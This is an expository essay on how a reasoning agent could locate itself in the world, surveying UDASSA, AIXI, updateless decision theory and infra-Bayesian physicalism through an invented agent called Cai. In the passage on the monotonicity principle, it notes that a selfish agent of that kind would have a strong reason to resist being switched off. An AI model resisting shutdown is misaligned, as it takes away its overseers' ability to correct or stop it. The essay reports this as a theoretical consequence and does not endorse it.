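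The idea later became known as *UDASSA*, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". *Summary of UDASSA* explains the two halves. The universal distribution weights patterns of information by the programs that print them, as Solomonoff induction does. The self-selection assumption tells observers to reason as if their present moment of experience were a random draw from all such moments. If n is the length of a program that creates a universe, and m is the length of a program that finds the moment in it, the pair contributes this much weight to the moment:

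1 / 2^(n + m)

Hutter looks for the single shortest pair, while Dai adds up the contributions of all the pairs that produce the same moment.

Finney guesses that for a universe like ours the second program could be shorter than 1,000 bits, compared with at least gigabytes for the experience itself. Vanessa Kosoy is much less optimistic. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, she describes the translation from quantum fields to what a camera sees as "something monstrous". Finney's figure looks too low. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, which is very little for a method of detecting nerve signals at the smallest scale of physics. By his own account, a single neuron would be as big as a galaxy at that scale. But even a bridge of a million bits would be tiny next to gigabytes of data, so the ordinary world would still be a much simpler hypothesis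 than a plain list of the experience. The length of the bridge matters more when comparing the ordinary world with another lawful world.

UDASSA also has the odd consequence that a larger brain gets more weight because it is easier to find. If a computer is twice as wide, high and deep, pointing to it takes 3 fewer bits, so an experience on it counts eight times as much. Finney tentatively accepts this, and remarks that moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer might be like taking a large chance of dying. A reader of a later essay on UDASSA suggested that a program could avoid this loss of weight by locating the computer while it is still large and then following it as it shrinks, which would take few extra bits.

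Dai himself gave up the approach. In posts from 2007, reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded him to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of him. Every copy must guess whether the die landed on 0, and the scientist will support his family if the guess is right. The ten equally likely results contain 100 copies in total, and 91 of them are in the world where the die landed on 0. But Dai would guess that it didn't, because that guess helps his family in nine cases out of ten. He concludes that a choice should depend on the weight of the outcomes it affects, not on the weight of the chooser's own experience.

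Even the 91 percent figure depends on how the bridge points to a copy. If it gives each copy's position separately, 91 copies have 91 times the weight of one. If it finds the original and then picks a copy from a list, each pointer needs about 6.5 extra bits, so the 91 copies together weigh the same as one and the chance of a 0 stays at 10 percent. Cai needs these weights to predict its own colours, but if it wants as many gray tiles as possible, it has no reason to care less about a world just because Cai is hard to find there.

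### The choice of language

All of these lengths depend on the language. Programmers can write a translator from any general-purpose language to any other, so switching languages changes the length of a hypothesis by no more than the length of the translator. But the translator may be far longer than the 4 bits that separate A and B. Suppose someone adds a 4-bit command for B's whole bridge, and this hardly affects the length of anything else. B's total falls from 70 bits to 44, and it now leads A by about 4 million to 1. Weighting bridge bits and physics bits equally can't prevent this, because a language with short words for certain bridges already favors them.

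*Computability of consciousness*, a mailing-list post from 1999, makes the same point with a couch. Its author could "cook the books" by designing a measuring device for which the couch corresponds very simply to Einstein's brain. Dai objects that there are infinitely many universal computers and that nobody knows what a justification for choosing one would look like. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) hopes that one will someday turn out to be the obvious standard, but admits this may sound unlikely.

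A reasoner that only makes predictions can do well even with a poor choice of language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence without randomness, changing the language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. They show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, they can construct a language in which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it ever departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero, so it never learns that its expectation about departing is wrong.

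Something similar could happen to Cai. If its language had a very short bridge that placed its memory in its motor, Cai might expect that moving would erase it. It would then stay still and never collect the evidence against that bridge.

Designers can reduce the danger by choosing a small general-purpose language before they know anything about the reasoner's data or hardware. That language would have no short word for the couch, so a bridge from the couch to Einstein's brain would need an enormous table. This excludes the most absurd bridges, but A and B could still rank differently under two sensible languages.

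### Very large universes

A short program can run every possible program by alternating among them, a few steps at a time. Its output contains every computable world, including Cai's. Cai could adopt this program as its physics and use the bridge to specify the right computation.

Cai gains nothing by this if bridge bits count in full. Hutter shows that a theory of this kind is longer than the ordinary theory by a constant, because the observer program has to contain the ordinary physics to pick out the right world. Suppose the program that runs everything takes 20 bits (another invented figure). The bridge then needs A's 60 bits of physics as well as A's 6 bits of bridge. The total is 86 bits, 20 more than A.

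If bridge bits count half, however, those 66 bits add only 33, and the giant universe's total falls to 53. It then beats both A, at 63, and B, at 55. Moving 16,000 bits of real physics into the bridge would save almost 8,000 bits. Giving bridge complexity less weight therefore favours a universe in which everything happens somewhere. Cai could still predict its colours, but its physical hypothesis would no longer be useful for working out how many gray tiles exist.

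Designers might want to count the bridge's complexity less anyway, since realistic bridges look complicated. Kosoy has considered choosing the physics for its short description and the bridge for being easy to compute, even if the bridge's description is long. Another researcher had tried a similar idea and run into the problem of giant universes, in which the bridge's unpenalized complexity went into selecting the needed computation.

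Kosoy replied that her version does penalize complexity moved into the bridge. The reasoner's prior treats the bridge as a finite automaton drawn at random, and a random automaton is very unlikely to be able to pick out one particular program. For a program of n bits and an automaton with m states, she puts the chance at roughly m^(−n), compared with 2^(−n) for getting the program directly as the physics. If n is 60 and m is 1,000, specifying the program takes about 600 bits in the bridge, compared with 60 in the physics. If the estimate is right, moving the program from the physics into the bridge makes a hypothesis less probable under her prior. But it is a rough estimate for one kind of bridge, and the other researcher was unsure whether the proposal avoided the problem.

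Finney worries about the opposite effect, that a theory with a very large universe may get too little weight. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe splits at every quantum event, and pointing to an observer in one branch might take more bits than writing out the observer's whole experience. But single-world theories with real chance need a similar number of bits. If an observer sees the results of 1,000 fifty-fifty events, naming the branch takes 1,000 bits. Encoding the results under a single-world theory also takes 1,000 bits, because the theory gives them a probability of 2^(−1000). Events that the observer never notices needn't add any bits. Each one doubles the number of suitable pointers and makes each pointer one bit longer, so under Dai's rule their total weight stays the same.

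A rival world can also come out more probable without any discount if its bridge is shorter. Suppose its physics is as short as ours and it contains a copy of the reasoner's data in a place that is easier to describe. As Kosoy points out to Filan, saving 100 bits makes a hypothesis 2^100 times as probable, or about 10^30. The reasoner would then be almost certain that it lived in the other world, even if the data there were about to continue quite differently. Nobody knows whether such a world exists among the short programs, but the size of that factor is one of Kosoy's reasons for wanting a method in which hypotheses don't need separate bridges.

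## Methods that derive the bridge or do without it

Bensinger also dislikes separate bridges, calling them "extremely awkward" in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* One reason is that designers may set the wrong penalty for complexity. Another is that they might choose a format for bridges that is too narrow for the experiences the reasoner has after a hardware upgrade.

He also considers an argument that a good reasoner should eventually stop using bridge hypotheses. If the world is purely physical, perfectly accurate beliefs should presumably match the world exactly, with no separate list of experiences.

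### Why a reasoner that learns needs a bridge

Bensinger replies that a unified world doesn't require a unified way of representing it. To learn, a reasoner needs perceptions that bring in new information and expectations that the information can change. If Cai had only perceptions, it would see colours without learning anything from them, and if it had only expectations, its beliefs would never change. It also needs a bridge between the two, because without one it would collect colours but never use them to revise its expectations.

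One of his readers described an agent that knows only about the world, so that each perception is a change in its model. This removes the list of experiences, but the agent still needs a rule for which signal changes which part of the model, and that rule is a bridge. Another reader worked out a formalism in which the agent maps every hypothesis onto an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules, which sounds like a bridge axiom.

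Bensinger's argument seems right, but it applies only to reasoners that update on data. He knew of one proposal it might not apply to, updateless decision theory, which Vladimir Slepnev and others had raised. He said he didn't understand it well enough to judge.

### Proving theorems about one's own program

An ordinary reasoner observes something, revises its probabilities and picks the action that now looks best. An agent that follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an approach Wei Dai started, instead compares complete policies, each of which maps every possible input to an output, and follows the best one without ever revising its probabilities. As Slepnev describes it, the agent knows its own program and searches for proofs that if the program maps inputs to outputs in a particular way, the world will turn out a particular way.

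Suppose that Cai can see whether the tile on its left is gray and can either push or wait. That makes four policies. Cai wants gray tiles, and its proofs might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| If the left tile is gray | If it isn't gray | Gray tiles in the end |
|---|---|---|
| wait | push | 7 |
| wait | wait | 5 |
| push | push | 4 |
| push | wait | 2 |

Cai chooses the policy in the top row. If it then sees gray, it waits. Cai uses the colour to select which part of the policy to follow, but doesn't change the probability of any hypothesis.

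Cai never assumes that its memory is in a certain capacitor. But to prove that a policy leads to seven gray tiles, it has to follow the physics of the grid, and somewhere in the proof it will locate its hardware by establishing that a certain group of transistors computes Cai's program. If the world contains three such groups, a full proof will cover all three. Cai will not identify a rock warming in the sun as its hardware, because the rock does the same thing under all four policies.

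UDT also handles the anvil quite naturally. Cai only has to prove that a policy of standing under anvils leads to crushed circuits and fewer gray tiles; it doesn't have to predict what being crushed would be like.

The agent still needs possible worlds and a weight for each, so the problem of the physical prior remains. It also needs a way to evaluate its goal in those worlds, which is hard if Cai wants gray tiles and the world consists of quantum fields. Finally, it must know its own program. If a magnet has altered the circuits, Cai may be proving theorems about a program it no longer runs.

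The search is also far too large for any real agent. Sixteen observations, each of one of three colours, can form 43,046,721 different series. If the agent chooses between two actions after each series, there are 2 to the power of 43,046,721 policies, and each needs a proof that goes from the laws of physics to the final state of the world. A real agent would therefore need a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate what it can't prove.

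Even with unlimited time, the method has a difficulty with the word "if", known as the 5-and-10 problem. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it finds a proof that it will take the 5. It can then prove that if it takes the 10, it will get nothing, because it won't take the 10. Because of that second theorem, it takes the 5, which makes both theorems true. The simple version of the method has this problem, and researchers have looked for proof searches that avoid it.

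### Treating whatever gives the same answers as oneself

Caspar Oesterheld came to a similar idea from decision theory. *Naturalized Induction: A Challenge for Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2017) shows how much a choice can depend on a bridge. In the paper's example, there are two possible worlds, each with one agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button gains 1 point in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. You know that you are the agent in world 1.

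Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely. If the agent in world 2 would also count as you, you can't tell which world is real, and pressing the button is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5 points on average. If that agent would not count as you, the fact that you exist rules out world 2, and pressing is worth 1 point. Whether to press therefore depends on whether the physical agent in world 2 is similar enough to you to count as you.

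Oesterheld suspects that no objective fact settles such questions, since there seems to be no way to test whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He instead considers the pragmatic answer that a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. This is behaviourist because only the results matter, not how the process produces them. In *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, Treutlein (2017) linked to a later essay by Oesterheld on this approach.

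Oesterheld's main doubt about his own approach is that it gives merge sort and insertion sort the same "subjective experiences", which he finds odd. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts the halves and combines them, while insertion sort puts one item at a time in its place. Both return the same sorted list every time, so on this approach anything that carries out one also carries out the other.

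Cai's trouble is more practical. On a list of a million items in random order, merge sort needs around 20 million comparisons and insertion sort around 250 billion. In the Heating Up game, where an agent that computes too much destroys its own prizes, an agent that took itself to be "either of the two" could badly misjudge its temperature. Cai also can't work out where a machine keeps its memory, and therefore what to shield from a magnet, just from knowing that the machine's answers match Cai's own.

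A behaviourist also has to know which physical events count as answers. A turning motor means "push" only under some interpretation, and under a contrived enough interpretation, a rock's answers will match Cai's too. So the approach still assumes a bridge for the machine's inputs and outputs, and removes only the part of the bridge that covers what happens inside.

Oesterheld also describes a way to avoid asking which matter is the agent. He adds an imaginary, non-physical copy of the agent, a *logical zombie*, to every possible world and has the agent pretend to be that copy. The agent never has to find itself, because the copy exists in every world by stipulation. The agent influences the physical world only through correlation. If it decides not to press the button, anything that reasons the same way probably won't press it either.

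Strangely, this means that in the case of the two buttons the agent never presses, even if world 2 obviously contains nothing that implements it, because it can't use its own existence as evidence against world 2. Oesterheld grants that mapping oneself onto a fiction is in a way "just a very wrong approach" to building bridges. One reader told him that UDT, as originally described, already worked like this. The approach also fails for agents that care only about what their actions cause. A zombie causes nothing, so such an agent would find all actions equally good.

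### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to derive the bridge from the physics with a general formula. Besides the danger of rival worlds with shorter bridges, they object that a Cartesian reasoner has to take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change as soon as every pixel of its camera goes black, even though "throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics." The condition "all pixels are black" is very short in the reasoner's own terms, so it adds only a few bits to the hypothesis, but it would be enormously long in terms of particles.

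Separating the physical hypothesis from the bridge hypothesis, as Hutter does, wouldn't fully solve the problem. His observer program already contains a description of the pixels, so it could include the exception while adding just as little complexity.

They also point out that a reasoner that takes its own existence for granted can't learn from theories of its origin. People count evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for it, and they can then use the theory to predict that heavy antibiotic use will produce resistant bacteria.

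Solomonoff induction learns a thousand-bit bridge after a fairly modest number of mistakes, which a defender of ordinary bridges might cite. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners may make far more mistakes for each bit. For example, if an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of n binary digits, each extra digit doubles the time it needs, and twenty digits allow about a million passwords.

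Their hypotheses are about two things at once: what programs output and what the physical world is like. An agent with limited time doesn't know what most programs output, so it can be uncertain about both. The formalism has these pieces:

- Γ is the set of possible answer sheets. Each sheet lists an output for every program the agent cares about, and most sheets contain wrong answers.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states. It can differ from one hypothesis to another, so one hypothesis may be about tiles and another about fields.
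- Θ is the agent's joint belief about which answer sheet is right and which physical state is real.

Θ is a set of probability distributions. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such a learner treats no distribution in its set as likelier than another, and picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, where loss is negative reward. For technical reasons, the members of the set are actually *contributions*, lists of weights that may add up to less than 1, and the set contains every contribution that is smaller than one of its members.

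### The bridge transform for one bit

The *bridge transform* takes Θ and adds a third item, α, the set of answer sheets that the physical world does not rule out. The universe counts as running a program if every sheet in α gives the same output for it, because the physical world then determines that output. If the sheets give different outputs, nothing physical depends on which output is correct.

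Let y be an answer sheet and x a physical state, and let elΓ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. Kosoy and Appel define the transform Br(Θ) as the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. for every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

The first condition means that θ gives weight only to triples in which the right answer sheet is among those left open. For the second, we replace the answer sheet y in each triple with s(y), delete any triple whose new sheet isn't in α (this is what χ does), forget α (this is pr), and check that the agent still considers the result possible. The idea is that if physics leaves an answer open, we can change it without contradicting what the agent believes about physics.

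The smallest case has one program that outputs a single bit, for example whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd. The two answer sheets are 0 and 1. The physical world is a register that holds 0 or 1. Cai has no idea what the program outputs.

In the first case, the register always holds a copy of the output, so Cai considers only two pairs possible, (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first. The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) represents the program not running while the register reads 0. If s changes the answer from 0 to 1, nothing is deleted, because 1 is in {0, 1}, and the pair (1, 0) remains. Cai considers that pair impossible, so the triple fails the test. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes, because the same change produces an answer outside {0}, so everything is deleted, and the empty contribution belongs to every Θ. A universe with a perfect copy is therefore certain to be running the program.

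Now suppose the register is stuck at 0, so the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0). This time, changing the answer in (0, {0, 1}, 0) gives (1, 0), which is possible, so the program might not be running.

A register that sometimes copies falls in between. Say that it matches the output 90 percent of the time:

| | Register reads 0 | Register reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output is 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

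Any weight on "the program isn't running and the register reads 0" must still fit Cai's beliefs when we change the output, so it can be at most 0.1, the smaller number in its column. The same limit applies to the other column, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.2. This makes sense because a register that copies the output 80 percent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise would match it 0.8 + 0.1 = 90 percent of the time.

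In general, the highest possible probability that the program isn't running is 1 − d, where d is the *total variation distance* between the two rows, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here are four registers:

| Register matches the output | d | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|
| always | 1 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 |
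| half the time | 0 | 1 |
| never | 1 | 0 |

The register in the bottom row always holds the opposite of the output. It contains as much information as a perfect copy, so it counts as running the program too.

If Cai can't tell whether it has a perfect copier or a perfect inverter, it has to transform each hypothesis separately and then average the results. Averaging first would give a register that matches half the time, and a universe with that register may not be running the program at all, even though each of the original universes certainly runs it.

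The example also shows why ordinary probabilities don't work. Suppose Cai gives the program exactly a 50 percent chance of outputting 0, and the register is stuck. If the program weren't running, we could change every 1 to a 0. But this change would put 100 percent of the weight on 0, where Cai allows only 50, so the test fails and the program counts as running even though nothing physical depends on it. Kosoy explains more plainly that the universe always seems to be running 2 + 2 if you already know the answer.

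### From one bit to an agent

To find itself, Cai includes its own program among those on the answer sheets, specifically what that program would do after each possible history of actions and colours. If the motion of a certain motor depends on what the program does after seeing gray, then the universe is running Cai's program on gray, and Cai is seeing gray somewhere in it. Cai doesn't need a separate bridge to link the motor to a decision or a circuit to a colour.

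Kosoy and Appel count a history as real only if the universe also ran the agent's program at each earlier stage of it. If a copy of the agent wakes up remembering sixteen colours that nobody ever showed it, that history doesn't count. They reject the updateless way of comparing policies, which supposes that the program follows the policy after every history, because it would make the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone had started up with fake memories, and an agent can't learn anything if it doesn't trust its memory.

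So Cai must take its memory as given, which is a problem if it needs to consider how a magnet could change that memory. It must also know its own source code and have a computer it can trust. Its possible actions and observations come from a fixed list, and everything happens within a fixed number of steps.

Most importantly, Θ must already connect outputs to physical states. The transform turns the belief that a motor depends on a program into the belief that the universe runs that program, but it can't be used to discover the dependence. Cai might discover it by reasoning, since how a grid containing Cai changes under the laws of the tiles will depend on what Cai's program outputs. Proving or even estimating this dependence is the same work Slepnev's agent does when it finds its transistors.

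The theory also counts a great many things as running a program. Marcus Ogren, a later writer on the theory, gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe would not be running that multiplication only if nobody had ever put it into a calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid. And if Cai knows that merge sort and insertion sort always agree, a universe that determines the output of one also determines the output of the other, so the theory doesn't distinguish them by their results any better than a behaviourist does. Cai could list the intermediate steps of each as separate programs, but then it has to know which steps matter.

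Goals also become claims about computations. An agent that wants diamonds cares about the simulation of whatever physics defines diamonds, and whether the universe runs it. Kosoy and Appel work this out in some detail for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The agent can keep the same goal when its physics changes from tiles to fields, because the goal is not defined in terms of either. This requires assuming that only computations have value, which someone who values diamonds for being made of carbon might not accept.

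### More computation is never worse

In the stuck register example, the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0), in which the program isn't running, passes the test, but so does (0, {0}, 0), in which it is running. Kosoy and Appel's transform can show that a program is definitely running, but never that it definitely isn't. They defend this by arguing that a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on the program.

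Now suppose that Cai wants a certain program not to run, because it simulates someone in pain. Cai assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Cai plans for the worst case, in which the program runs whatever Cai does. Every action therefore has an expected loss of 1, so the preference can't affect any choice. Only preferences for more computations over fewer affect what Cai does.

Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the loss never goes up when the universe runs more programs. They call this the *monotonicity principle*. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room or being in a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome for the agent, and having both (in different copies) must be the best. The agent may prefer either room to the other.

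This has consequences that few people would accept. The destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome. Creating another world, causally cut off from this one, can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an additional copy of itself is never bad. In the loss function that Kosoy and Appel construct for selfish agents, only the best-off copy counts. A selfish agent of this kind would avoid dropping an anvil on itself, but it would also have a strong reason to resist being switched off.

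Kosoy and Appel find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also suggest that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that perhaps someone who prefers death to a terrible life should be understood as doubting that death is the end. As a last resort, they say, people could accept the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

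### Removing the restriction

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presents definitions that avoid the principle and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the original transform *liberal* and replaces it with a *conservative* one. It works like this:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the contributions that leave the most answers open, that is, those in which the universe runs no more programs than it has to.
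3. Add back whatever results from changing the answers within α, so that an answer counts as possible whenever physics leaves it open.
4. Fill in the mixtures and the smaller contributions, so that the result is again a proper infra-Bayesian belief.

A perfect copy is still definitely running the program. A copy with a stuck register is now definitely not running it. For the register that matches 90 percent of the time, the answer changes from "at most 20 percent" to 20 percent. Cai can now prefer that a painful simulation not run, and act on that preference. A selfish agent with several copies can care about all of them, not just the one that is best off.

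The older, liberal transform has the advantage that when an agent learns something that makes its beliefs more precise, the transform never adds a possibility it had previously excluded. The conservative transform can, as Ogren shows with a small example that has one physical state and one program with two possible outputs. At first, the agent has no idea which output is right. Nothing forces the physical state to depend on the output, so the conservative transform makes the agent certain that the universe isn't running the program. When the agent becomes certain of the output, the program counts as running, even though the physical state hasn't changed. The liberal transform would have allowed for this possibility from the beginning.

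Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the contributions that leave the most open, but in 2021 they called this an easy way out and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren considers the restriction resolved and says the largest gap is the missing connection to learning theory. Nobody has defined a suitable measure of how much a physicalist agent loses while it learns, or proved a limit on that loss. Until someone does, it is hard to tell how much the lost property matters. Ogren also hopes for a short list of requirements that only one transform could satisfy, which would show whether the conservative transform is the right one or only a convenient one.

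He also acknowledges that the formal guarantees researchers hope for will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. The theory can describe a magnet erasing Cai's memory as a physical event like any other, but it can't guarantee that Cai will reason well afterwards.

### Algorithmic idealism

UDT and infra-Bayesian physicalism both assume a physical world and have the agent locate itself in it. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), the physicist Markus Müller instead denies that the agent is fundamentally located in a world. He starts with the question of what an agent should believe it will experience next, and treats the external world as something that emerges from the answer.

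Müller motivates this with a story about a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run a simulation of him after his death. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that this isn't a real question, because there is a human being now, there will be a computer later, and the patient already knows all the facts. Müller thinks the patient still lacks an answer he badly needs. Nobody could get that answer by experiment from outside, since the simulated person would report having woken up in either case. If Müller is right, a reasoner could have a complete and correct physical hypothesis and still not know what it would experience.

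His earlier essay, *Mind before matter* (2018), gives the idea a mathematical form. An agent passes through a series of states, each a string of bits, and the law that gives the probability of the next state is Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is normally a method for predicting the world, but here its predictions are correct by definition, because there is no deeper fact that could make them wrong.

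The law favours short programs, so regularities tend to continue, and this produces an apparent world. Suppose a bit in the agent's state has been 1 a thousand times in a row. A program that now switches to 0 has to contain the moment of the switch, which typically takes about 10 more bits for a number of that size, so it has about a thousandth of the weight of one that keeps printing 1. After a million repetitions, the extra length is about 20 bits, and the switch is about a thousand times less likely than it was after a thousand repetitions.

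The same applies to more interesting regularities. A short program might simulate a planet and output what one creature on it perceives and remembers. If the agent's states keep matching that output, the law's predictions get closer and closer to the program's. The agent will then do very well by assuming that it is the creature and that the planet still exists when it isn't looking. The essay calls this assumption a "convenient fiction" for predicting the future. The approach also avoids the problem of *Boltzmann brains*, brains that form by chance out of random matter and fall apart moments later. Müller concludes that you should never bet on being one, however many the universe contains, because a sudden collapse into chaos would break every regularity so far.

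Müller needs no bridge and no location, but he assumes that the agent has a series of states and that a finite amount of information can describe each one. He also still has the problem of choosing a language, and the choice now affects what is true, not only what a reasoner initially guesses. An agent such as Cai wants gray tiles in places it will never see, so it matters a lot to Cai whether those tiles are real or only convenient to assume.

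Brain damage is a hard case for any view that treats experience as more basic than matter. An injury to one part of the brain can take away a person's speech, and an injury to another can take away the ability to form new memories. Physicalists explain this by saying that the injured part produced the lost ability. Müller can't make that the basic explanation, because in his view brains belong to the emergent world. He has to treat the connection as one more regularity. The short program that best predicts the agent's states includes a brain, and when that brain is injured, the program's next output is a state with fewer words or memories in it. In ordinary cases, this leads to the same predictions as neurology.

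It is less clear what happens when the damage removes memories on which the regularities depend. In the 2018 version, the next state depends on all the earlier ones, so the lost memories still affect the agent's future although nothing in its present state records them. The essay acknowledges that a law based only on the present state would be more natural, and describes finding one as an open problem. But under such a law, an agent that forgot nearly everything would also lose much of what tied it to one particular world, and its next experience might have little to do with the hospital bed where others see it lying.

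Müller disagrees with the neurologist even more about complete destruction. He concludes that shutting down a computer simulation doesn't generally end the experiences of the people in it. By the same reasoning, an anvil that crushed a tenth of Cai's circuits would leave Cai duller, much as an engineer would expect, but an anvil that crushed all of them might not end Cai's experiences. Bensinger regards expecting experiences to continue after such destruction as AIXI's central mistake. Watching what happens to other machines wouldn't settle the matter, because on Müller's view only the machine under the anvil could find out.
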